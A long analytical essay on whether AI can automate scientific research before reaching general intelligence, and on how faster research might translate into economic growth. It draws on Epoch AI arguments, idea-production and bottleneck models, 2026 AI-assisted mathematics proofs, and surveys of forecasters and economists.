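He first illustrates how AI could learn the work with a deliberately impractical example, in which an AI plays a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, and human judges score the results. He expects the real process to be piecemeal. Companies would train some AIs to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs to allocate the work. Each might be a separate product with its own revenue. Eventually, some set of them could do everything in research that used to require a person.

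Even if a collection of specialised systems would be enough for TAI, TAI might not come well before AGI. If the collection could do every remote job, most people would call it AGI, and only forecasts that require a single system, such as Metaculus's, would not count it. For TAI to come much earlier than AGI, research must need a much narrower set of skills than the economy as a whole. Karnofsky thinks it might, but his sketch includes AIs that learn from textbooks and brainstorm as people do, and AI with those abilities could probably learn many other jobs.

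The definition of PASTA also doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work. If AI does 90 of them instantly, the project goes ten times as fast, and if AI does 99, it goes 100 times as fast. But if AI gradually takes over the first 90 hours across 30 years, research speeds up by only about 8 percent a year, and new ideas may become harder to find at a similar rate. Computers have already taken over calculations and simulations that once occupied many scientists, and progress did not accelerate dramatically. Karnofsky's argument is about the end of this process, when no human steps remain and the number of researchers depends only on the number of machines. Automated science is much less likely to be transformative if the last few human steps take decades to disappear.

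### What research consists of

*PreScience* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, describes a scientific paper as the outcome of choices about whom to work with, which earlier work to build on, what to contribute and how to communicate it. Scientists also have to do the experiments, check the results and find funding. The table gives rough ratings of what each of these tasks demands in an experimental science such as biology. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down.

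| Part of research | Breadth of knowledge | Physical skill | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | High | None | High |
| Forming hypotheses | Medium | None | Medium |
| Designing experiments | Medium | Little | High |
| Running experiments | Low | High | High |
| Analysing data | Low | None | Medium |
| Checking results | Medium | High, if someone must repeat the experiment | Medium |
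| Persuading colleagues and funders | High | Little | High |

Fields differ most in how they run experiments and check results. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and software can check their proofs. In AI research, an experiment is a program, so it requires computing power rather than manual work, and benchmarks provide a quick but imperfect check. Biologists have to handle physical samples and wait for cells or patients to respond. AI should therefore automate mathematics first, then AI research, then biology. Choosing problems is hard in all three, because it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth the effort.

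In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett examined the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, which here includes writing, coding and mathematics. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

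If all 14 tasks took equal time and AI did those six instantly, medical research would go 1.75 times as fast. That would help medicine greatly, but it is far from an explosion. Some of the labels are debatable. Erdil and Barnett count planning and directing a study of a disease as more than abstract reasoning, yet an AI could do much of it by email. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that many need either physical presence or skilled use of a computer. AI has since become much better at using computers, so the physical tasks are now the better evidence for their argument.

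A laboratory might keep human technicians for the physical work and let AI decide what they do. This would fall short of PASTA because people would still do part of the work, but it could be transformative if good ideas are scarcer than good technicians. The view that specialised systems suffice is most plausible for this division of labour.

### Whether automating all of research takes something close to AGI

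Erdil and Barnett think that fully automating research would require AI to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, manage long, complicated projects and run physical experiments. They argue that AI with these abilities can also do most other jobs, and that it will have taken over many routine ones earlier. They therefore reject the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else".

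The list of abilities is convincing, but an AI that can do a job may still be too expensive to use for it. Suppose an AI costs $300 an hour to run. A company would use it to replace a researcher who costs $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour, but not a bookkeeper who costs $50 an hour. This AI would be too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys or as AGI on LEAP's definition. Research could therefore be fully automated before AGI arrives on either definition, even if the AI has all the skills that AGI needs.

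The possible gap between the dates depends partly on agency, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without much guidance. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the main disagreement about AI timelines is whether agency is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Erdil expected AI to drive substantial economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. The person who posted the summary had not listened to the podcast, so these figures need some caution. So two people can agree that ordinary work will be automated before research and still disagree by 20 years about when TAI will come.

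If agency is the hard part, AI could become very good at short, well-defined pieces of research and remain poor at running a project. Scientists would then have a powerful tool, but not PASTA. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes a similar distinction for the job of one Epoch researcher, who wrote it. It gives dates by which AI might complete particular tasks from that job well enough for real use, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with over 40 parameters. The researcher says that these dates don't mean they expect to lose their job by early 2029.

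### Automating AI research first

AI research may be the exception to Erdil and Barnett's order. A forum post written in reply to them, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why companies might automate it before most other remote work:

- AI researchers earn so much that replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive to run.
- The best researchers may be far more productive than average ones, so extra intelligence is worth more in research than in most jobs.
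- One excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, so an unreliable AI can still be useful. A surgeon can't work that way.
- Few regulations require a human to do the work.
- AI companies understand the job and own detailed records of how people do it.

If this happens, automated researchers could work on whatever AI still lacks for general intelligence. AGI might then follow soon, in which case the distinction between PASTA and AGI would hardly matter for a forecast. The AI Futures Model has this structure.

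Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated AI research would accelerate for long. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that a self-sustaining explosion in software progress was about as likely as not if research effort was the only input. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and if they can't easily replace experiments with thought, the acceleration will stop when compute runs short.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. A standard formula shows what this would mean for AI research. If research effort *R* and experimental compute *C* both start at 1 and matter equally, the pace of progress is

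(½*R*^−0.43 + ½*C*^−0.43)^−2.33

When *R* grows without limit and *C* stays at 1, the pace approaches 2^2.33, or about five. Adding AI researchers can't raise it above that level without more compute.

If ideas got no harder to find, a fivefold pace would still produce ten years of progress in two, which may be enough to reach AGI. The example is therefore better evidence against an endless explosion than against a short gap between automated AI research and AGI. Erdil and Barnett also admit that they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and the limit disappears if it is 1 or more.

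They also argued from history that programming tools and laboratory equipment had already automated large parts of research, with only marginal effects on its pace. A commenter on the forum post objected that AI had become very good at coding only recently and that organisations had not had time to adapt. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports the commenter's objection, at least for AI research.

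The forum post also points out that AI could improve chip technology, which would relax the limit on compute. Its author thinks that, more likely than not, targeted automation of AI research will matter most and lead to the automation of other work, but admits to having thought about the question less than the Epoch AI researchers have.

### Whether ordinary work matters more

Erdil and Barnett argue more broadly that most of AI's economic value lies outside research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this by official estimates, and Epoch AI doubles that figure to include public research, which brings research's share to about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning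 on the job.

If automation multiplied research's contribution to productivity growth by ten and changed nothing else, growth would rise from 1.9 to 5.5 percent. Growth would reach 30 percent only if that contribution were multiplied by about 70. Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to growth. But they think the same technology would be worth more in other work, since the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

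These statistics probably understate research's contribution to growth, because much of the growth they attribute to equipment came from machines that somebody first had to invent. Without new inventions, companies would eventually run out of worthwhile machines to buy. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that research may have benefits that aren't captured in the data. But they calculate that even if research caused all the growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, 1 percent more research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, while 1 percent more labour would raise it by 0.6 percent.

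Economic value is also only one way to judge a transformation. According to the forum post, automated research in chips, hacking and weapons could give a country more power than broad automation would, even if it added less to output. A commenter adds that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its effect on productivity. Karnofsky's definition of TAI covers such changes, but a definition based on growth mostly excludes them. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that PASTA could lead to explosive growth than against the claim that it could lead to TAI as Karnofsky defines it.

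They expect several waves of job losses, obvious to everyone, before AI has transformative effects. If they are right, the lack of large employment effects by late 2026 suggests that TAI is not close, but it is very weak evidence of that if AI companies automate their own research first.

### Mathematics in 2026

The most impressive results of 2026 in automated science were in mathematics. In May, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems.

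OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, claims to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how OpenAI produced the proof. About 100 AI agents first worked for 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations. Some 10,000 agents then spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step.

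The effort relied on people to choose the problem. OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The rumours turned out to be about a version of the Euler equations, but they led OpenAI to the problem it chose.

The proof is less settled than some headlines implied. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, while noting the controversy. International Business Times stressed that the proof had not been independently verified and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. The Lean version makes a logical error unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

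On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced results worth publishing on about 9 percent of them. An independent advisory group of mathematicians commented on how to release the papers but did not endorse the findings.

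A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI also told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His doubt is about how much help the model had, which doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

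On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 percent confident in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Five days after the announcement, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.

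Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he says he doesn't yet fully understand. On the same day, he and Buckmaster released their own Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside the team had checked that proof, and that its authors had not yet released a numerical certificate it depends on.

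These results show that AI can now form and prove hypotheses at the highest level in at least one field, though people still choose most of the problems. They don't favour any of the four positions much, because mathematics needs no physical skill and has the best automatic checks of any science, and Erdil and Barnett had already listed mathematical reasoning among the tasks that suit AI best. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, AI can be superb at part of research without being general, as Karnofsky supposed. But he sketched a set of narrow systems built for separate roles, whereas OpenAI credits its October results to an internal frontier model and Alpöge used Claude.

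Proofs that nobody understands also raise the question of whether understanding is one of the human activities AI has to automate. The economist Filipe Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, argues that people can't use knowledge they don't understand, so experts who can explain AI's results become more valuable. OpenAI's advisory group likewise said that people need time to understand the October results and connect them to existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If people have to explain every result before it can be used, they still limit how fast science advances. Human explanation matters less if other AIs can build on a proof directly, or if the result is a drug or a battery that people can test without knowing how AI found it.

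### Research without an automatic check

Evidence from other kinds of research is thinner and less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, and the original authors may have been harsh judges of a rival attempt at their own question. Still, the results fit the table of research tasks, because there are quick tests for engineering but not for good scientific judgement.

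OpenAI's claims are consistent with this. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, so the system speeds up researchers without replacing them. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

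Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Human staff supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the trend deserves more attention than the exact level. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger acceleration must therefore come from AI helping with work that people lead, as Anthropic's staff also told METR. Still, the rise over six months is very fast, and it is the best support so far for the view that AI research will be automated early.

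In biology, the leading example is in dispute. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the AI may have contributed much less than the announcement suggested. Similar disputes are likely to become common, because scientists now discuss unpublished ideas with AI and it is hard to tell afterwards who thought of what.

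None of these cases comes close to PASTA. They are consistent with AI doing more and more of the well-defined work while people decide what is worth doing. That could be a stage on the way to full automation, or automating the remaining judgement could turn out to be as hard as building general intelligence.

### What LEAP's panel expected of AI in science

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI in science between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes claim. LEAP's median forecasts were:

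| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of recently approved drugs' US sales that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that are "AI-engaged" | – | about 30% | – |

If either the Riemann proof or a Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI has done by 2026 what the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of happening by 2027. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Some of the optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his team was close to solving one of the problems. One pessimist cited the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious.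 Many pessimists also relied on the institute's rule that at least two years must pass between publication and a prize, so some of their low estimates may reflect this waiting period more than doubts about AI.

The drug forecasts depend on clinical trials, which take years however good the AI is. Panelists noted that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered the last phase of trials and that approval typically took over ten years. For 2040, superforecasters expected a 45 percent share of sales, while experts expected 25 percent.

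Even these shares imply a modest acceleration. If companies would not otherwise have found any of the AI-discovered drugs, a 25 percent share raises sales of new drugs by a third, and a 45 percent share raises them by about 80 percent. If the AI-discovered drugs replace others, total sales may not rise at all. A panel that expected PASTA well before 2040 would probably have given higher figures, though if PASTA arrived late, there would be little time for trials.

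The forecast for papers shows even less about automation. "AI-engaged" papers made up about 3 percent of the total in 2022, so experts expected a tenfold rise in eight years. But researchers identify these papers from their abstracts, and a paper may count even if a scientist used AI only to sort images. Some panelists pointed out that the figure could also be too low if AI becomes so common that nobody mentions it.

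### Observations that would separate the four positions

The positions predict different orders of events.

| Position | What should happen first |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems suffice | Laboratory science becomes several times faster while AI still fails at many ordinary remote jobs |
| Automating research takes something close to AGI | Research speeds up moderately until AI can do most remote jobs, and then both change together |
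| AI research comes first and soon yields AGI | AI companies can do without their researchers while most other employers have changed little, and AI with broad skills follows within a year or two |
| Ordinary work matters more | AI replaces large numbers of workers outside research while companies still need their researchers |

More solved problems in mathematics won't do much to show which of the four positions is right, since all four allow for them. A better test would give the same AI two sets of projects, with each project long enough to take a skilled person several months. One set would be open-ended research, judged by scientists who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. The other would be ordinary remote jobs, such as running a company's accounts or organising a conference. If AI succeeded at the ordinary jobs much earlier, Erdil and Barnett would be right about the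 order. If it succeeded at both around the same time, automating research would probably take something close to AGI.

If AI succeeds at research before it can do ordinary jobs, two views would remain plausible, and the fields in which it succeeds could help to tell which is right. If it succeeds only in AI research, that would favour the view that AI companies will automate their own work first, and the gap to AGI would be the time until those companies' AI could also do ordinary jobs. If it also succeeds in biology, with technicians following its instructions, but still can't do ordinary office jobs, that would be the best evidence that science can be automated without general intelligence.

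## From automated research to faster economic growth

Even if AI can automate science, faster research may not lead to much faster economic growth. Researchers would have to keep making discoveries even as they get harder to make, and companies would have to turn those discoveries into goods and services. Economists' models of both steps help explain how someone can expect extraordinary AI but economic growth of only 3 or 4 percent.

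### The idea-production equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use the efficiency of algorithms, which doubles when a model of given ability takes half as much compute to train.
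- d*A*/d*t* is the amount by which technology improves in a year.
- *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If *λ* and *β* are both 1, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles, unless research effort doubles too. Steady progress therefore requires ever more research, as economists have found in industries from farming to computer chips.

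AI could supply that extra research. Suppose that AI does all of it, and that each 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by *s* percent, because the AI gets better or cheaper to run. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λs*−*β*). Growth accelerates if *λs* is greater than *β*, stays constant if they are equal, and fades if *λs* is smaller. Here are the waits for four successive doublings of technology when *λ* and *β* are 1 and the first doubling takes ten years:

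| *s* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 years | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |

In the bottom row, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 34 years. Real technology would reach some limit first, but it might change enormously before then. In the top row, progress slows even though AI does all the research. Machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion only if they improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, though the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

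### How slow steps limit the whole

AI is also likely to do only part of the research for some time. Suppose that 70 percent of the work on a project runs 20 times faster and the other 30 percent is unchanged. A project that took 100 hours now takes 3.5 hours for the automated part and 30 for the rest, or 33.5 in total, so it runs about three times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work runs *k* times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

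1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

If AI did 70 percent of a 100-hour research project instantly, the rest would still take 30 hours, so the project could be finished at most 3.3 times as fast. Automating 80 percent of the work would help more, even if that part were done only 20 times as fast, because the project would then take 24 hours, a speed-up of 4.2 times.

A speed-up that stops there raises growth only temporarily. With *λ* and *β* equal to 1, tripling research effort triples the growth rate of technology at first. As ideas get harder to find, growth falls back towards its old rate, leaving technology about three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep rising, either because AI takes over more of the steps or because there are ways round the slow ones.

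### When researchers can get round the slow steps

The limit of 3.3 assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks as before. If automated tasks are nearly free, researchers may redesign their projects to use more of them. A chemist who would previously have synthesised 100 compounds might instead simulate 10,000 and synthesise only the best five. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table again assumes that 70 percent of the work is automated, and that researchers can move their time freely between tasks.

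| Elasticity | Speed-up when AI is 20 times faster | Limit when AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mixture) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 1 | 8.1 | none |

Researchers can also run projects in parallel. If the slow 30 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow, a scientist can start other projects in the meantime and complete many more each year, even though no single project finishes sooner. That doesn't work if each experiment depends on the result of the last, or if all the projects need the same scarce machine.

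Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. If the elasticity is 1 and coding takes a third of researchers' time, eight times as much code exactly doubles their output, and if coding takes half, output rises 2.8-fold. The estimate assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as before, but AI may well write longer code than people did. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

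Some limits in AI research depend little on how people spend their time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only one of two algorithms that a system needs. Even if the improved algorithm comes to need almost no compute, the other still needs as much as before. An algorithm may also be close to its maximum efficiency. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

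Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, but that may only mean that companies looked for methods suited to the growing supply of chips and would have found others if the supply had been fixed.

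### Whether AI research has reached the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress was already self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep accelerating it without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- *The return to research.* Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they set this to 1. It plays the role of *λ*/*β* in Jones's equation.
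- *The effect of algorithms on capability.* On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in their equation.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive. To see whether gains had been that large, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with AI. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 percent per point, less than the required 15 percent,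 and the staff probably exaggerated.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threshold depends heavily on growth rates that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year at the frontier. They also note that the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold. Changing these figures changes the threshold considerably:

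| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

With tenfold algorithmic progress, a productivity gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 4 percent, the last eight must have raised it by about 14 percent each, which is almost at the threshold.

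In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They do not appear to have revised the estimate since METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, as METR's page about the paper showed no change on 21 November.

In that assessment, staff reported twice the productivity gain with Anthropic's best internal model as they had with Mythos 5. At 15 percent per ECI point, productivity doubles in five points, so these reports would meet the threshold only if the newer model were at most about five points ahead. Even then, research effort would rise by less than the staff's productivity because it also depends on compute.

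METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, each improvement to AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects die out. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and acceleration may take a while to become visible when it is above 1.

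Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a number of about 0.6 (9 divided by 15). A one-unit improvement would lead to another 0.6 units, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If people and chips kept increasing at a steady rate, algorithmic progress would speed up until it was 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback, then stay at that pace. The pace could therefore double with feedback that is strong but not self-sustaining.

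### From better AI to a larger economy

Even self-sustaining AI progress might have little effect on economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help produce everything else. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because the results are easier to check. AI could then keep improving its own efficiency without getting much better at other work, such as running a hospital.

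Economic growth could also feed back into AI. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. This is already happening within AI companies, but it would accelerate the whole economy only if AI raised total output enough to pay for the investment.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments that AI could cause explosive growth, meaning roughly a tenfold acceleration, the threshold that forecasters often use for TAI. Its main argument is that AI would let a country expand its workforce by building more equipment. If a country doubles its equipment today but keeps the same workforce, output less than doubles. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the country can double its workforce too by buying chips and robots, and output doubles. The additional output also pays for research, so output eventually more than doubles.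 Human populations once grew in a similar way, since better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. That stopped when richer families began having fewer children, but owners of AI have no such reason to stop buying it.

They add that the AI workforce could grow very fast, and that automating many jobs within a few years would itself raise output sharply. Neither is guaranteed. In an economy where machines do all the work, 40 percent of output goes into new machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth depends on how long a machine takes to produce output worth its cost. If it takes one year, the economy grows by 30 percent a year (40 minus 10). If it takes three years, growth is only about 3 percent. Replacing workers therefore leads to explosive growth only if machines pay for themselves quickly or technology keeps improving.

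Erdil and Besiroglu also consider objections to explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs to production, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive, but are unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI and how tight the physical limits would be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. That condition is closer to full automation of labour than to automated science, so the figure doesn't cover every route to TAI.

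The objections about scarce inputs apply the bottleneck calculation to the whole economy. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever AI can't produce, and slow growth in those sectors limits overall growth. Land, energy and permission to build may be scarce even if AI can do every job. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

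Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, published in 2025, combines many of these arguments in one simulation. Its inputs include the effective compute needed to automate all work, the rates at which investment improves chips and algorithms, how easily one task can replace another, and the cost of expanding investment quickly. The model projects investment, the share of tasks that AI does, and economic output year by year.

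The results are especially sensitive to the compute requirement. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Epoch estimated, a requirement 1,000 times higher delays full automation by about three years. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same increase would delay it by more than six years. How easily tasks can replace one another matters more for growth before full automation, because it determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. GATE is therefore more useful for working out the consequences of an assumption about compute than for choosing the assumption.

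### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people directly how AI would affect American economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They usually combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". They had contacted 4,866 experts, but few were willing to spend the eight hours the survey took on average. The organisers classed only two of the economists as well known. They weighted the economists' results by experience and region so that the sample would resemble the people invited.

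Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- *Slow:* AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate:* AI handles almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

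An ability counts only if AI can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it doesn't have to be widely used. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave 45, 42 and 13 percent, and the public gave 41, 41 and 18. AI experts also considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

They then forecast average yearly growth, both overall and if the rapid scenario comes true. Growth had averaged 2.4 percent over the previous five years.

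| Median growth forecast | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid | 80% range, 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

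The rapid scenario resembles many definitions of AGI, but no group's median forecast is close to 30 percent growth, even two decades later. The economists' 3.5 percent is below the 4.1 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast. Even the AI experts' median 90th-percentile forecast is less than a third of the growth threshold for TAI. A few respondents forecast much higher growth. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled everyone's full distributions, so the pooled results can't show how much probability respondents gave to explosive growth.

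Even a modest increase in growth compounds over time. An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario than under the same economists' overall forecasts.

### Why very capable AI might bring growth of only 4 percent

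Economists most often cited delay as the reason, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Delay easily explains the forecasts for 2025–2029, since the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but it is less convincing for the late 2040s. Although large gains would begin between 2050 and 2070 if AI took as long as factory electrification (two to four decades), AI that can do most jobs could help companies reorganise, which electric motors could not.

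Economists also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Ageing or a trade war might lower yearly growth by about a percentage point, which would matter far less if AI added 25 points than if it added one. Shortages of energy and chips are a better explanation, because they could limit AI's contribution to growth however capable it became. Some economists thought rapid AI progress might harm growth by causing unrest or driving people out of work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62 percent now.

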